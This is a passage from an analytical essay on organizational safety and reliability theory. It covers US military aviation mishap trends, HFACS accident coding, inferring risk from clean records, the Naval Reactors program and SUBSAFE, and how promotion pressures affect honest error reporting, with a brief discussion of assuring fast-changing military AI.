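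The timing suggests that carrier improvements, usually the first explanation given for the fall in the Navy's accident rate, were only part of the cause. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* credits three British inventions: the steam catapult, the mirror that guides pilots down, and the angled deck, which lets a pilot who misses the cables take off again without hitting parked aircraft. But the naval rate had already fallen by almost 40 percent between 1945 and 1953, and a chronology from the Naval History and Heritage Command shows the Navy still approving angled-deck refits in the mid-1950s. The Air Force's rate also fell steeply, though it had no carriers.

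Both services also got better aircraft, especially once jet engines became dependable. They created safety centers that investigated accidents and circulated the lessons. In the late 1950s the Navy set up squadrons to train crews on a new type of aircraft before they joined the fleet, and in 1961 it introduced NATOPS, a program of standard operating procedures for each type. The Navy's aviation safety school now teaches more than 750 officers a year.

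High-reliability theorists would emphasize the training and procedures, while engineers would emphasize the aircraft and decks. The effects are hard to separate statistically because the changes overlapped and reached most of the fleet. Between 1977 and 1992, naval mishaps with mechanical or environmental causes fell faster than mishaps that investigators attributed to human factors, which gives some support to the engineers' explanation, at least for the later part of the decline. But better maintenance also prevents mechanical failures, and maintenance depends partly on organization.

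### The recent rise

Concern about a reversal began before the current increase. Air Force Times' *New in 2019* (2019) described a review of 5,500 accidents in which its sister publication, Military Times, found that accidents in manned aircraft had risen 39 percent since 2013. The Air Force's Class A mishaps had declined, but its less serious Class C mishaps had increased. Congress set up an independent commission to investigate.

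The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) put the losses from fiscal 2013 to 2020 at 224 lives, 186 aircraft and $11.6 billion. Another 26 service members died in mishaps while the commission was working, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding*. *Survey of 198 Military Aviation Deaths Finds Insufficient Training, Fatigue Common Factors* (2020) reports that fatigue and shortages of training and staff were key factors in many of the 2013 to 2020 mishaps. The commission wanted more flying hours, better professional development for mechanics, and a joint safety council reporting to the deputy secretary of defense. It also asked leaders to stop funding the military through continuing resolutions, the stopgap measures Congress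 passes when it has not agreed on a budget.

Five years later, Pentagon data that Senator Elizabeth Warren obtained showed a further increase. Across the services, the Class A rate was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2020, according to the Associated Press story *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (PBS News, 2025). Over the same period, the rate for the Apache attack helicopter rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, and the rate for the C-130 transport plane nearly doubled.

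The story also reported that the Marine Corps' rate had nearly tripled, which is hard to reconcile with the Naval Safety Command's tables. They list three Marine aviation mishaps in both 2020 and 2024, so the rate could have nearly tripled only if flying hours had fallen by almost two-thirds, which they did not. With so few mishaps, comparing two years is a poor guide to a trend. The Marines had one mishap in 2021 and eight in 2022, so the 2024 count is triple that of 2021 but less than half that of 2022.

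Later data are mixed. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 54 Class A mishaps across the services in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The Air Force had its fewest in a decade in 2025, while the Navy's rate rose. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* that the total across the services had passed the 2025 total by late July 2026. The Navy ended fiscal 2026 with 16 aviation mishaps of all kinds, its most since 2014.

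The Navy's increase is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the underlying risk rose. Mishaps are rare enough that annual totals vary even if the risk stays the same. At the average rate for 2015 to 2024, the Navy could have expected about 15 flight mishaps in 2025 and 2026 combined, and it had 22. If mishaps occur independently, chance alone would produce 22 or more in about one in twenty such two-year periods. The Naval Safety Command uses a similar calculation to decide when a change in its rates is probably more than chance.

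The Navy has not named a single cause for the rise in accidents. Many of the worst incidents involved ships deployed to conflicts, according to Steve Walsh's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026). Harder operations might explain the rise without any decline in crew quality, although a high-reliability organization is supposed to cope with a high tempo.

The Pentagon's response gives some support to Sagan's doubts about learning. In January 2026 it created a task force on aviation mishaps, and in April Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Congress that continuing resolutions were harming safety by delaying money for flying and maintenance. The commission had made a similar point in 2020. Military leaders apparently understood the problem, but good practice in squadrons could not fix it because the remedy depended on Congress passing a budget.

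### Looking for causes above the cockpit

An accident rate cannot show whether pilots, commanders or budgets were to blame. To learn that, someone has to read the investigations and sort the causes. For years the Air Force gave each mishap one primary cause, which Air Force Safety Center (2003) grouped as operations, logistics and maintenance, or miscellaneous. A mishap involving a tired pilot on a badly planned flight would probably have counted under operations, and the totals would not have shown the bad planning.

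Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, psychologists who worked on naval aviation safety in the 1990s, designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They drew on the psychologist James Reason's argument that errors by people at the front line often depend on hidden weaknesses further up the organization. HFACS sorts an accident's causes into four levels, and a coder can record several causes at each level.

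For example, in October 2025 a student pilot in an Air Force OA-1K Skyraider II, a light attack plane, reached for the wrong fuel control and shut off the supply, which forced a crash landing, according to *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash* (Scanlon, 2026). The table shows what a coder would look for at each level.

| Level | What it covers | Applied to the Skyraider crash |
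|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations of rules | The student moved the wrong control. |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication, weather, equipment layout | Were the controls easy to confuse? Was the student tired or overloaded? |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, unsuitable assignments, failure to correct a known problem | Had instructors seen other students make this mistake? |
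| Organizational influences | Money, staffing, policy, climate | Why did the Air Force accept this layout? Did the course allow enough practice? |

Only the first row is a finding. The other rows are questions that investigators may not have asked. If they didn't, the database will contain a single entry for pilot error, and the organization will seem to have had nothing to do with the crash.

Large studies differ on how often the causes of accidents are supervisory or organizational. Shappell and colleagues (2007), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, coded 1,020 American civil aviation accidents and found that most causes involved the crew or the environment, and far fewer were supervisory or organizational. Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels*, coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and found that slightly more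 than a quarter of the causes were supervisory or organizational. They also found that failures at the top of the organization tended to occur together with poor supervision, and poor supervision with the conditions that lead pilots into error.

The difference may be real, since an air force controls its pilots' training, assignments and rest much more closely than a small charter company does. It may also reflect differences in the accident reports. A report on a small civil crash may include little about management, and a coder cannot classify a cause that is not in the report.

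Li and Harris found a suggestive link between the levels, but all their cases were accidents, so Perrow's complaint about investigators applies. They would also need to know how common poor supervision was on flights that landed safely.

Even a full military investigation can emphasize events at the front line. An Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. According to *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Shepardson, 2026), the Army's report cited systematic failures, but the key factor was two broken radio transmissions that kept the helicopter crew from hearing critical details. In HFACS, a broken transmission is a precondition. A coder would still have to decide whether to add an organizational cause for a system in which losing a few words could lead to a collision.

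### Do coders agree?

Because this takes judgment, researchers need to check whether two people reading the same report choose the same causes. The percentage of accidents on which they agree is misleading when a cause is rare. If two coders each mark an organizational cause at random in 5 percent of accidents, they will agree on 90.5 percent of the accidents, almost always because both left the cause out. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which is zero when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and one when they always agree.

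Li and Harris reported kappas between about 0.44 and 0.83 for the Taiwanese accidents, depending on the category. Researchers commonly treat 0.6 as good agreement, so agreement was good for most categories but only moderate for some. But Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found that users of the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS disagreed too often for the results to be dependable. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell judged HFACS reliable overall in a 2015 review, though Wiegmann and Shappell had invented the system.

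Coders find it harder to agree when the categories are more detailed. The US Department of Defense's version has more than a hundred specific codes, and two coders may both see a supervisory failure but choose different codes for it. The broad levels are therefore more trustworthy than the specific codes. Coders can also agree and still be wrong, because both will choose "pilot error" if the report they are reading mentions nothing else.

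Organizational causes do appear in HFACS statistics when investigators have looked for them. But the statistics probably understate these causes, because a pilot's mistake leaves traces in the wreckage and the flight recorder, while a decision to cut training hours may have been made years earlier by several offices.

### What a clean record proves

Aviation has enough accidents to calculate a rate. Nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident, and it is unclear how much this shows about the system's safety, though people often cite it as proof.

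If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with such a record to be the value of *p* that would produce it only 5 percent of the time. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So *pn* is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

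The Enterprise made about a million arresting-gear settings without a recorded loss, so the upper bound on its loss rate is three per million, which would still be impressive.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. Treating each year as one trial gives an upper bound on the risk of 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year, which would mean one detonation every 27 years on average. The actual risk may be far lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate risk from a clean record, gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year, and knowledge of how the weapons work might justify a much lower estimate. But this record alone cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

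Counting weapon-years instead of calendar years makes the risk sound smaller but leaves the danger to the public the same. If the world had an average of 30,000 nuclear weapons over the period, it accumulated about 2.4 million weapon-years without an accidental detonation, and the upper bound falls to about 1.2 per million for each weapon per year. But with 30,000 weapons, the bound on the risk of at least one detonation is still about 3.7 percent a year.

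The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but it has changed. The United States ended airborne alert in 1968 and took its bombers off ground alert in 1991, and engineers have made the weapons harder to set off by accident. Today's risk is probably lower as a result, which makes the early years weaker evidence about it. Counting only the 35 years since 1991 raises the upper bound to 8.6 percent a year. Past experience also counts for less whenever a force replaces its equipment or software. Naval reactor designs change slowly, so each year's experience can be added to a record of thousands of reactor-years.

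It would take about 3,000 years without an accidental detonation, under unchanged conditions, to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one is below one in a thousand per year. Evidence about such rare catastrophes therefore has to come mostly from near misses, tests of components, and analysis of how those components could interact.

### Which theory the numbers favor

The aviation record favors the optimists. Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, but a fiftyfold reduction in serious accidents is hard to reconcile with any theory that good management and better engineering achieve little. The record supports high-reliability theory and the safety engineers about equally, because training, procedures and equipment improved together. Serious accidents still happened, however. The Navy's average rate meant about eight Class A flight mishaps a year, and the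 increase since 2024 suggests that a force can lose some of its gains.

Perrow could fairly reply that the services might eliminate thousands of ordinary accidents, such as the student's mistake with the fuel control, and still have the few normal accidents he was trying to explain. HFACS cannot test this because it classifies failures by people and organizations and has no category for an interaction that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Every accident it codes will therefore tend to look preventable.

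The nuclear record is even less useful for choosing between the theories. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a thousand per year, and a pessimist puts it at one in a hundred. The chance of 81 years without one would be 92 percent under the optimist's estimate and 44 percent under the pessimist's. The record is only about twice as likely if the optimist is right, so someone who started with strong reasons to believe the pessimist should still believe the pessimist.

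## Naval reactors and slow-changing technology

The US Navy's reactors are probably the strongest military example of long-run reliability. They have powered ships at sea since 1955, with crews living close by, whereas nuclear weapons mostly sit in storage or on alert. High-reliability theorists can credit the Navy's training and discipline, but engineers can answer that the Navy has kept to one well-understood kind of reactor for most of that time.

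### The record and who checks it

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors, reported that it was operating 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. It claims that "there has never been a reactor accident", nor a release of radioactivity that harmed people's health or the environment. A program summary printed in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* put the total at more than 7,700 reactor-years on 273 reactors by August 2025.

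Even 7,600 reactor-years without an accident leave some doubt about the true accident rate. By the 3/*n* rule, this record is compatible with a rate as high as about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, which would mean one roughly every 26 years in a fleet of 97 reactors.

The program mostly checks itself. It writes and enforces its own safety standards, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) describe the monitoring on the program's behalf in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*. The Navy tests water, sediment and marine life in the harbors its nuclear ships use. A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from each harbor at least once a year, though Naval Reactors is partly in that department. Some states do their own monitoring.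 The Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed harbors and agreed with the Navy's results, but its latest reports date from 2005. These checks would probably expose a serious leak in port, but they would not expose a near miss inside a reactor compartment.

Routine radiation exposure is a better guide to how the program has changed than the absence of a rare accident, which might be due to luck. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that the combined exposure of sailors and workers in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships. Because the program measures exposure every year, luck can't explain such a large fall.

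Naval Reactors' operations have still left contamination at Department of Energy sites that the program must clean up, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The program estimates its environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, much of it for disused buildings.

### One office from design to disposal

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. By law, the program is responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design through operation to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run them. The office that approves a pump therefore also hears from the sailors who repair it. The developers of Aegis had much less contact with the people who would use their display.

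The director serves an eight-year term, much longer than most admirals spend in one job. A director who stays that long is likely to face the consequences of his own decisions. Two of Rickover's successors, Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald, completed their terms, but John Richardson left after three years to lead the Navy.

Technical authority is separate from operational command. A fleet commander decides where a submarine goes, but headquarters engineers make the major technical decisions about its reactor. Their representatives work full-time in the shipyards. A captain in a hurry to sail cannot relax the reactor's requirements on his own. Captain Beling of the Forrestal had no comparable office with the authority to refuse the old bombs.

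Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and the current director told senators that he still interviews hundreds of them (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Those who pass spend 24 weeks studying reactor theory and another 24 learning to operate a real reactor. They have to qualify again when they join a ship, and later pass an engineering examination set by headquarters. Rickover wanted operators to know both what a procedure required and why it worked. That standard comes close to the nearly full technical knowledge that La Porte and Consolini found in successful organizations.

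The program also expects people to put small problems in writing. Rickover had captains and his representatives report to him directly, so that bad news did not pass through layers of managers. According to Mueller and colleagues, staff follow up even the smallest audit findings so that the same fault does not recur. A NASA study of the program (2003) found that critical decisions needed the agreement of every relevant technical manager. If nobody disagreed, managers had to make sure someone had examined the question critically.

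### Reactors that forgive mistakes

Naval Reactors describes its reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and stable enough to handle changes in power without immediate action by the crew. The stability comes largely from the cooling water, which also slows neutrons and so makes them better at splitting uranium atoms. If the reactor gets too hot, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens by itself. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because it gives the crew more time to work out what has gone wrong.

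The Navy tried liquid sodium as a reactor coolant in the submarine Seawolf, which went to sea in 1957. After the ship's first period of service, Rickover chose pressurized water for every later design. The program tests new technology in a reactor on land before using it in the fleet. Engineers also take apart used cores to compare their performance with the designers' predictions.

Naval reactor technology changes slowly compared with most military technology. Houston said that the reactor plant for the new Columbia-class submarines had taken more than two decades to develop, and the Navy expects those submarines to serve for over 40 years. The program also recently refueled two older submarines, its first refuelings of that class in nearly 15 years. It used cores that had been in storage for several decades, which would not have been possible if it had redesigned its reactors every few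 years.

But Naval Reactors has kept changing its designs. NASA counted 27 plant designs by 2003, when the fleet had accumulated about 5,400 reactor-years. That averages 200 reactor-years per design, and engineers also learned something about each new pressurized-water reactor from earlier ones.

### Thresher and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment, which made the reactor shut down. Without propulsion the submarine could not drive itself upward, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks.

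The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident because it has found no evidence that the fuel melted or leaked. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers returned to the wreck several times, most recently in 1998. The researchers found traces of radioactive cobalt from the cooling system in the sediment, but nothing from the fuel. Surveys of the Scorpion, a nuclear submarine that sank in 1968, gave the same result.

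This definition makes sense for judging the danger to the public, but it leaves out part of the danger to the crew. Shutting down at the first sign of trouble is usually safest for a power station, while a submarine deep underwater may need the power to survive. After the accident, Rickover's engineers changed their procedures so that crews could restore propulsion faster.

The Navy responded to the loss with a certification program called SUBSAFE. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) described its history to Congress. The program covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each of these parts, the builder must keep written proof of what it is made of, who worked on it and how it performed in tests. The Navy will not certify a submarine without this proof, and anyone who later opens a certified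 system must document the work. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless a separate group of engineers agrees, and another office audits both groups.

Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines in peacetime: Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine; Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not fully certified. At the earlier rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. SUBSAFE very likely made some difference, but it probably does not account for all of the improvement, because submarines also became better in other ways and certification would not have prevented the collision that sank Stickleback.

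### Soviet reactor accidents

The Soviet navy offers a rough comparison. It also had strict discipline, a large budget and leaders who badly wanted nuclear submarines, but its reactor accidents repeatedly killed people.

In July 1961 the reactor cooling system of the submarine K-19 leaked in the North Atlantic. It had gone to sea without a backup cooling system, so crew members built one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks. In 1968 part of the reactor core overheated in K-27, an experimental submarine whose reactor was cooled by liquid metal, and nine men died. In August 1985 workers near Vladivostok were refueling K-431 when they lifted the reactor's lid too far. The control rods came up with it, which started an uncontrolled chain reaction, and the explosion killed ten.

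There were other accidents, but these three are enough for a simple calculation. By a rough estimate, the Soviet and Russian navies have accumulated 6,000 reactor-years, which gives one such accident per 2,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the US program would have had about four in its 7,600 reactor-years, with about a 2 percent chance of having none. The difference between the two navies is therefore unlikely to be luck.

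The reason for the difference is less clear. K-19 and K-431 used pressurized water, as American submarines do, so the basic reactor type does not explain it. The Soviet Union rushed to build its first nuclear submarines to catch up with the United States, and its shipyards had weaker quality control. It also hid its failures. An article published by the Naval Submarine League describes risky disposal of radioactive waste as common in the Soviet navy and often concealed. The US Navy was more careful but not always strict by today's standards, since it dumped solid radioactive waste at sea until 1970.

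### Cheating and false records

Rickover's system has not eliminated dishonesty. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for about a month and invented the results. The Navy removed the captain from command.

A larger case came to light in February 2014 at the program's training site near Charleston, South Carolina. Instructors there had been sharing the answers to an examination that qualified them to supervise a reactor's crew. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years before a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors from the nuclear program.

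SUBSAFE depends on records that outsiders produce. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarines. The paperwork looked complete, so the inspectors who relied on it had no reason to suspect a problem.

None of these cases led to a reactor accident or the loss of a submarine. This may be partly luck, but it also suggests that wide design margins matter because they protect a ship when its crew or suppliers do not behave as they should. Dishonesty among instructors went undetected for seven years, which would have been a serious danger in a program that relied on every instructor's honesty.

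The program's defenders can also cite the Charleston case, because a sailor did report the cheating and the Navy acted at once. But that one report came after seven years, and in a culture that encourages people to report problems, someone should have spoken up sooner. Frequent examinations with careers at stake may also have given people more reason to cheat.

### What NASA learned

NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) described SUBSAFE that December. Six weeks later, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch.

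In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both high-reliability and normal-accident theory but thought neither entirely fit the accident. The board held up Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as examples of how to manage serious risks. It recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund the authority so that shuttle managers could not use its budget to pressure it.

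The board also found that NASA already had some of the right rules on paper. Officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, much as any sailor can on a flight deck. But engineers who worried about the foam struggled to be heard, which suggests that copying a rule from a reliable organization does not ensure that employees can use it.

NASA also made the mistake of treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. Foam had struck shuttles many times without causing a disaster, and managers came to see this as evidence that the strikes were not dangerous. Naval Reactors can learn from a small deviation because its engineers know how the reactor should behave. NASA's managers had no comparable understanding of what foam could do to a wing, so they grew more confident with each safe return even though the risk to the next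 flight was no lower.

### Culture, money, control or simplicity

Money is only part of the explanation. The program has asked for $2.39 billion for 2027, or about $25 million for each of its 96 reactor plants, and the Navy pays for the ships separately. The shuttle program lost Columbia while it was spending more than $3 billion a year on a handful of vehicles.

A strong culture is not enough either. In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring dozens. Other charts aboard showed a possible hazard, but the crew had not copied it onto the chart they were using. Most of the submarine's officers had come through Naval Reactors' selection and training, and the reactor kept working, but the habits they learned there had not made navigation equally safe.

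Good training can do harm when people apply it to a system that behaves differently. The operators on duty during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had all served in the nuclear Navy. Both in the Navy and at the plant, they had learned not to let water fill the tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, so they cut back the cooling water. The habit was probably much less dangerous on a small naval reactor, which gives off less heat after it shuts down.

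A small, simple reactor can also be unsafe. In January 1961 three servicemen died at SL-1, an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho, when one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The reactor's design allowed a single rod to start a runaway chain reaction. Naval Reactors designed its own plants so that one rod could not do this.

That leaves central technical control as the most distinctive part of the explanation. Naval Reactors controls both the design and the crew, so it can remove a hazard from the machine when it can't reliably train people to avoid it. But this control is useful only if the people who have it understand the technology. The Soviet Union was also highly centralized, and its leaders used their power to send K-19 to sea before it was ready. The US record most likely depends on putting engineers in charge of a technology they understand and letting them refuse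 to rush.

If so, the record does not refute Perrow, since the Navy's engineers did something close to the redesign he recommended. But it counts against his pessimism about organizations, because an organization with enough authority can change the system as well as its own behavior.

### When the technology keeps changing

It is hard to say what the example of the naval reactors program means for much military AI, which its makers replace every few months and whose failures nobody can list in advance. Some of the program's practices look easy to copy. An engineering office could have the power to block a software release, no matter who wants it. Managers could require somebody to argue against each major decision, and users could report small oddities directly to the people who built the system. NASA and the Columbia board both assumed that such methods could work outside the nuclear Navy.

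In the naval reactor program's early years, Rickover's team took a new kind of power plant from an idea to a working submarine in less than seven years, and by the early 1960s several different designs were at sea. None had a long operating record, yet the program had no reactor accident. Its practices must have contributed to safety while the technology was still changing quickly.

But even then, engineers could foresee much of what might go wrong, such as a reactor losing its cooling water or producing too much power. They could calculate how hot the fuel would get and build in a safety margin. It is unclear what a margin would mean for software whose errors nobody can predict. Reporting small deviations is also less useful when people cannot tell a deviation from normal behavior. NASA's 2003 study does not settle the question, because its team left software for later meetings.

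Frequent replacement also keeps each version's safety record short. If a force runs 100 copies of a program and replaces it every three months, each version accumulates only 25 years of use, compared with an average of 200 reactor-years for each naval design. By the 3/*n* rule, 25 years without a serious failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 12 percent a year for each copy. Earlier versions' records could lower that figure only if the new version behaves enough like them.

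Unlike a reactor, software can go through millions of simulated cases before anyone uses it, which may reveal many ordinary faults. But a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, or that a computer generated from their assumptions, so it is least useful for finding the unforeseen failures that matter most here.

An independent technical office and honest reporting would probably make a fast-changing system safer, but they could not provide the assurance that Naval Reactors has built up over decades. To get closer to that assurance, a force would have to keep using the same version of the system in its most dangerous jobs for years and accept that an adversary might be using something newer.

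## Reporting errors in a military career

Any safety program depends on what people are willing to tell their superiors, as the long-hidden exam cheating near Charleston showed. Reporting mistakes is hard in an armed force because the superior who hears about one may also write the evaluation that decides whether the person who made it gets promoted. Sagan expected fear of blame to interfere with learning for this reason, while the Berkeley group's account of the flight deck was more hopeful.

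### One accident, two investigations

The services try to separate learning from blame by investigating a serious accident twice. In one investigation, a safety board looks for causes so that the service can prevent another accident. Its members can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use a protected statement to discipline anyone. A pilot can therefore admit to the board that he was exhausted or skipped a checklist. The board's conclusions about causes have the same protection, which the services call safety privilege.

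A second investigation, run by a commander or a legal board, collects evidence for other purposes, including lawsuits and discipline. Its members get the flight recorder and the wreckage but not the confidential statements, so they have to interview the witnesses again. Military law lets anyone they suspect of an offense stay silent. Their findings can lead to a reprimand, loss of command or a court-martial.

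The Supreme Court upheld this separation in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). An Air Force pilot injured while ejecting from his plane had sued the makers of the ejection equipment, who then demanded the confidential statements from the safety investigation. The government argued that witnesses would be less frank if their statements could end up in court, and the justices unanimously allowed it to withhold them.

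The protection covers only what the pilot said, so the legal investigators can still punish him if the cockpit recorder shows the same mistake. It also keeps the frankest account of an accident from outsiders who might check it. Congress partly addressed this in 2021 by creating a council of safety officials from all the services. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Safety Council* section, the council may collect privileged information and must ensure that each service tracks what happens to the recommendations from both kinds of investigation.

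### Where just culture draws the line

Safety privilege applies after an accident, but most mistakes don't cause one. To learn about the mistakes that don't, an organization needs a just culture, a reporting system that treats honest error as information and reserves punishment for recklessness or intent. A widely used version by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. A mechanic who misreads a number and tightens a bolt too little has made an error, and his supervisor should console him and fix the confusing manual. If he skips a second inspection because everyone in the squadron does so when they are busy, he has gradually stopped noticing the risk and needs coaching. If he signs for a part that he knows is cracked, he is reckless and deserves punishment.

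The psychologist James Reason recommended judging an error by asking whether someone else with the same training might have done the same thing in that situation. If other mechanics might have taken the same shortcut, punishing the one who did will not make the next one safer. But people can disagree about where risk-taking ends and recklessness begins, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that it matters more who decides. In a squadron, the commander usually decides, and the commander's own staffing decisions may have made the shortcut normal.

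A simple calculation shows why the penalty for an honest report matters so much. Suppose an officer thinks a mistake has a probability *q* of coming to light if he says nothing. Discovery would do his career damage *D*, and reporting the mistake himself would do damage *R*. If he cares only about his career, he will report it when

R < qD

If an unreported mistake has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, a service member does better to report it only if the penalty for reporting is less than a tenth of the penalty for discovery. If his superiors punish reported mistakes as harshly as discovered ones, he does better to stay silent whenever he has any chance of avoiding discovery.

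Civil aviation deliberately keeps *R* low. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and removed their names. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident.

### Zero-defect careers

Military promotion tends to raise *R*. Under the American "up or out" system, officers passed over twice for promotion generally have to leave. When Congress set up the current system in 1980, the guidelines were to promote about 80 percent of eligible officers to major, 70 percent to lieutenant colonel and 50 percent to colonel, or the naval equivalents. At those rates, 28 of every 100 officers competing for major would reach colonel (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28). Most evaluations are full of praise, so one recorded mistake can easily decide who misses out,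 and officers call the result a zero-defect culture.

A superior can also remove a commander for "loss of confidence" without proving misconduct, as the Navy did with the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman after a collision in February 2025. One carrier captain told Rochlin and colleagues that a hundred things outside his control could "wreck" his career.

Until the rules changed in 2021, senior leaders could remove some damaging material from a junior officer's promotion folder. The new rules required promotion boards to see reprimands, removals from command and adverse findings going back to January 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The change made it harder for commanders to hide serious misconduct, but it also gave honest officers another reason to keep mistakes off the record.

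### Dishonesty in Army reports

The best-known evidence of how such pressure affects reporting is *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), in which two retired officers at the Army War College described discussions with scores of officers, from captains at training bases to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff. Most at first denied that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes they started to talk about "fudging" and "checking the box", and then they gave examples freely.

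Many of the false reports concerned training that nobody had time for. An earlier War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Unless they could combine some of the training, they could complete at most 86 percent of it, but their superiors expected 100 percent. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish everything required before a deployment. One squad had its smartest member take an online course nine times so that each soldier would have a certificate.

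These lies may have been harmless, but others concerned equipment and combat. A captain had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, though he expected all of them to break down if anyone ordered him to move. Some units in Afghanistan and Iraq did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a set of slides. Others fired back at attackers without accurate coordinates, and people who knew about it kept quiet. Commanders rated the local forces they advised as poor at the start of their own tours and much better near the end.

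The people who received these reports often knew they were unreliable. A Pentagon staff officer said he used to submit inaccurate data himself. If a unit reports 100 percent whether or not it has done the work, its superiors learn nothing from the figure. They can discount it, but they still can't tell which units are in trouble.

The study shows that officers at several ranks were familiar with false reporting, but not how common it was. Wong and Gerras did not choose officers at random or say how many admitted to each practice, and they pressed those who were evasive. They acknowledged in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* that false reporting may have gone on quietly in most large bureaucracies. Even if so, it matters more in an army, because a commander may rely on a false report when sending vehicles into battle.

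### Minor accidents and near misses

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety found a similar weakness in aviation, though it described more neglect than lying. Its members visited more than 200 organizations and promised not to identify the people who spoke at their meetings. They found that investigations of the worst accidents, known as Class A mishaps, were generally thorough. Reports on less serious Class C mishaps were often incomplete, even though safety officials thought these mishaps could be the best warning of worse accidents. About seven in ten Class A reports recorded at least one human-factors cause, compared with three in ten Class C reports.

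The commission's counts of flight mishaps also allow a rough comparison of the services:

| Service, 2013–18 | Class A | Class C | Class C per Class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 93 | 1,720 | 18.5 |
| Navy | 52 | 369 | 7.1 |
| Army | 63 | 275 | 4.4 |
| Marine Corps | 44 | 122 | 2.8 |

The Air Force recorded more than six times as many minor mishaps for each serious one as the Marine Corps did. Part of the difference probably comes from the aircraft, because minor damage to an expensive plane can qualify as a Class C mishap, and an engine failure that a large transport survives may destroy a helicopter. But the Marines' ratio would also be lower if they reported fewer of their minor mishaps, so a low count of minor mishaps is not good evidence of safety.

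The Pentagon already required the services to run programs that collect warnings before a crash. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, crews report hazards and their own mistakes without fear of being identified. A companion program analyzes recorded flight data for signs of risky flying, such as unstable landings. The commission found that the services had not fully adopted these programs and that nobody enforced the requirement. It contrasted this with the airlines, which shared safety data with the government and reduced their fatal accident rate by 83 percent in about a decade. Data sharing was only one of many changes in those years, but pilots elsewhere had used it successfully and the military was neglecting it.

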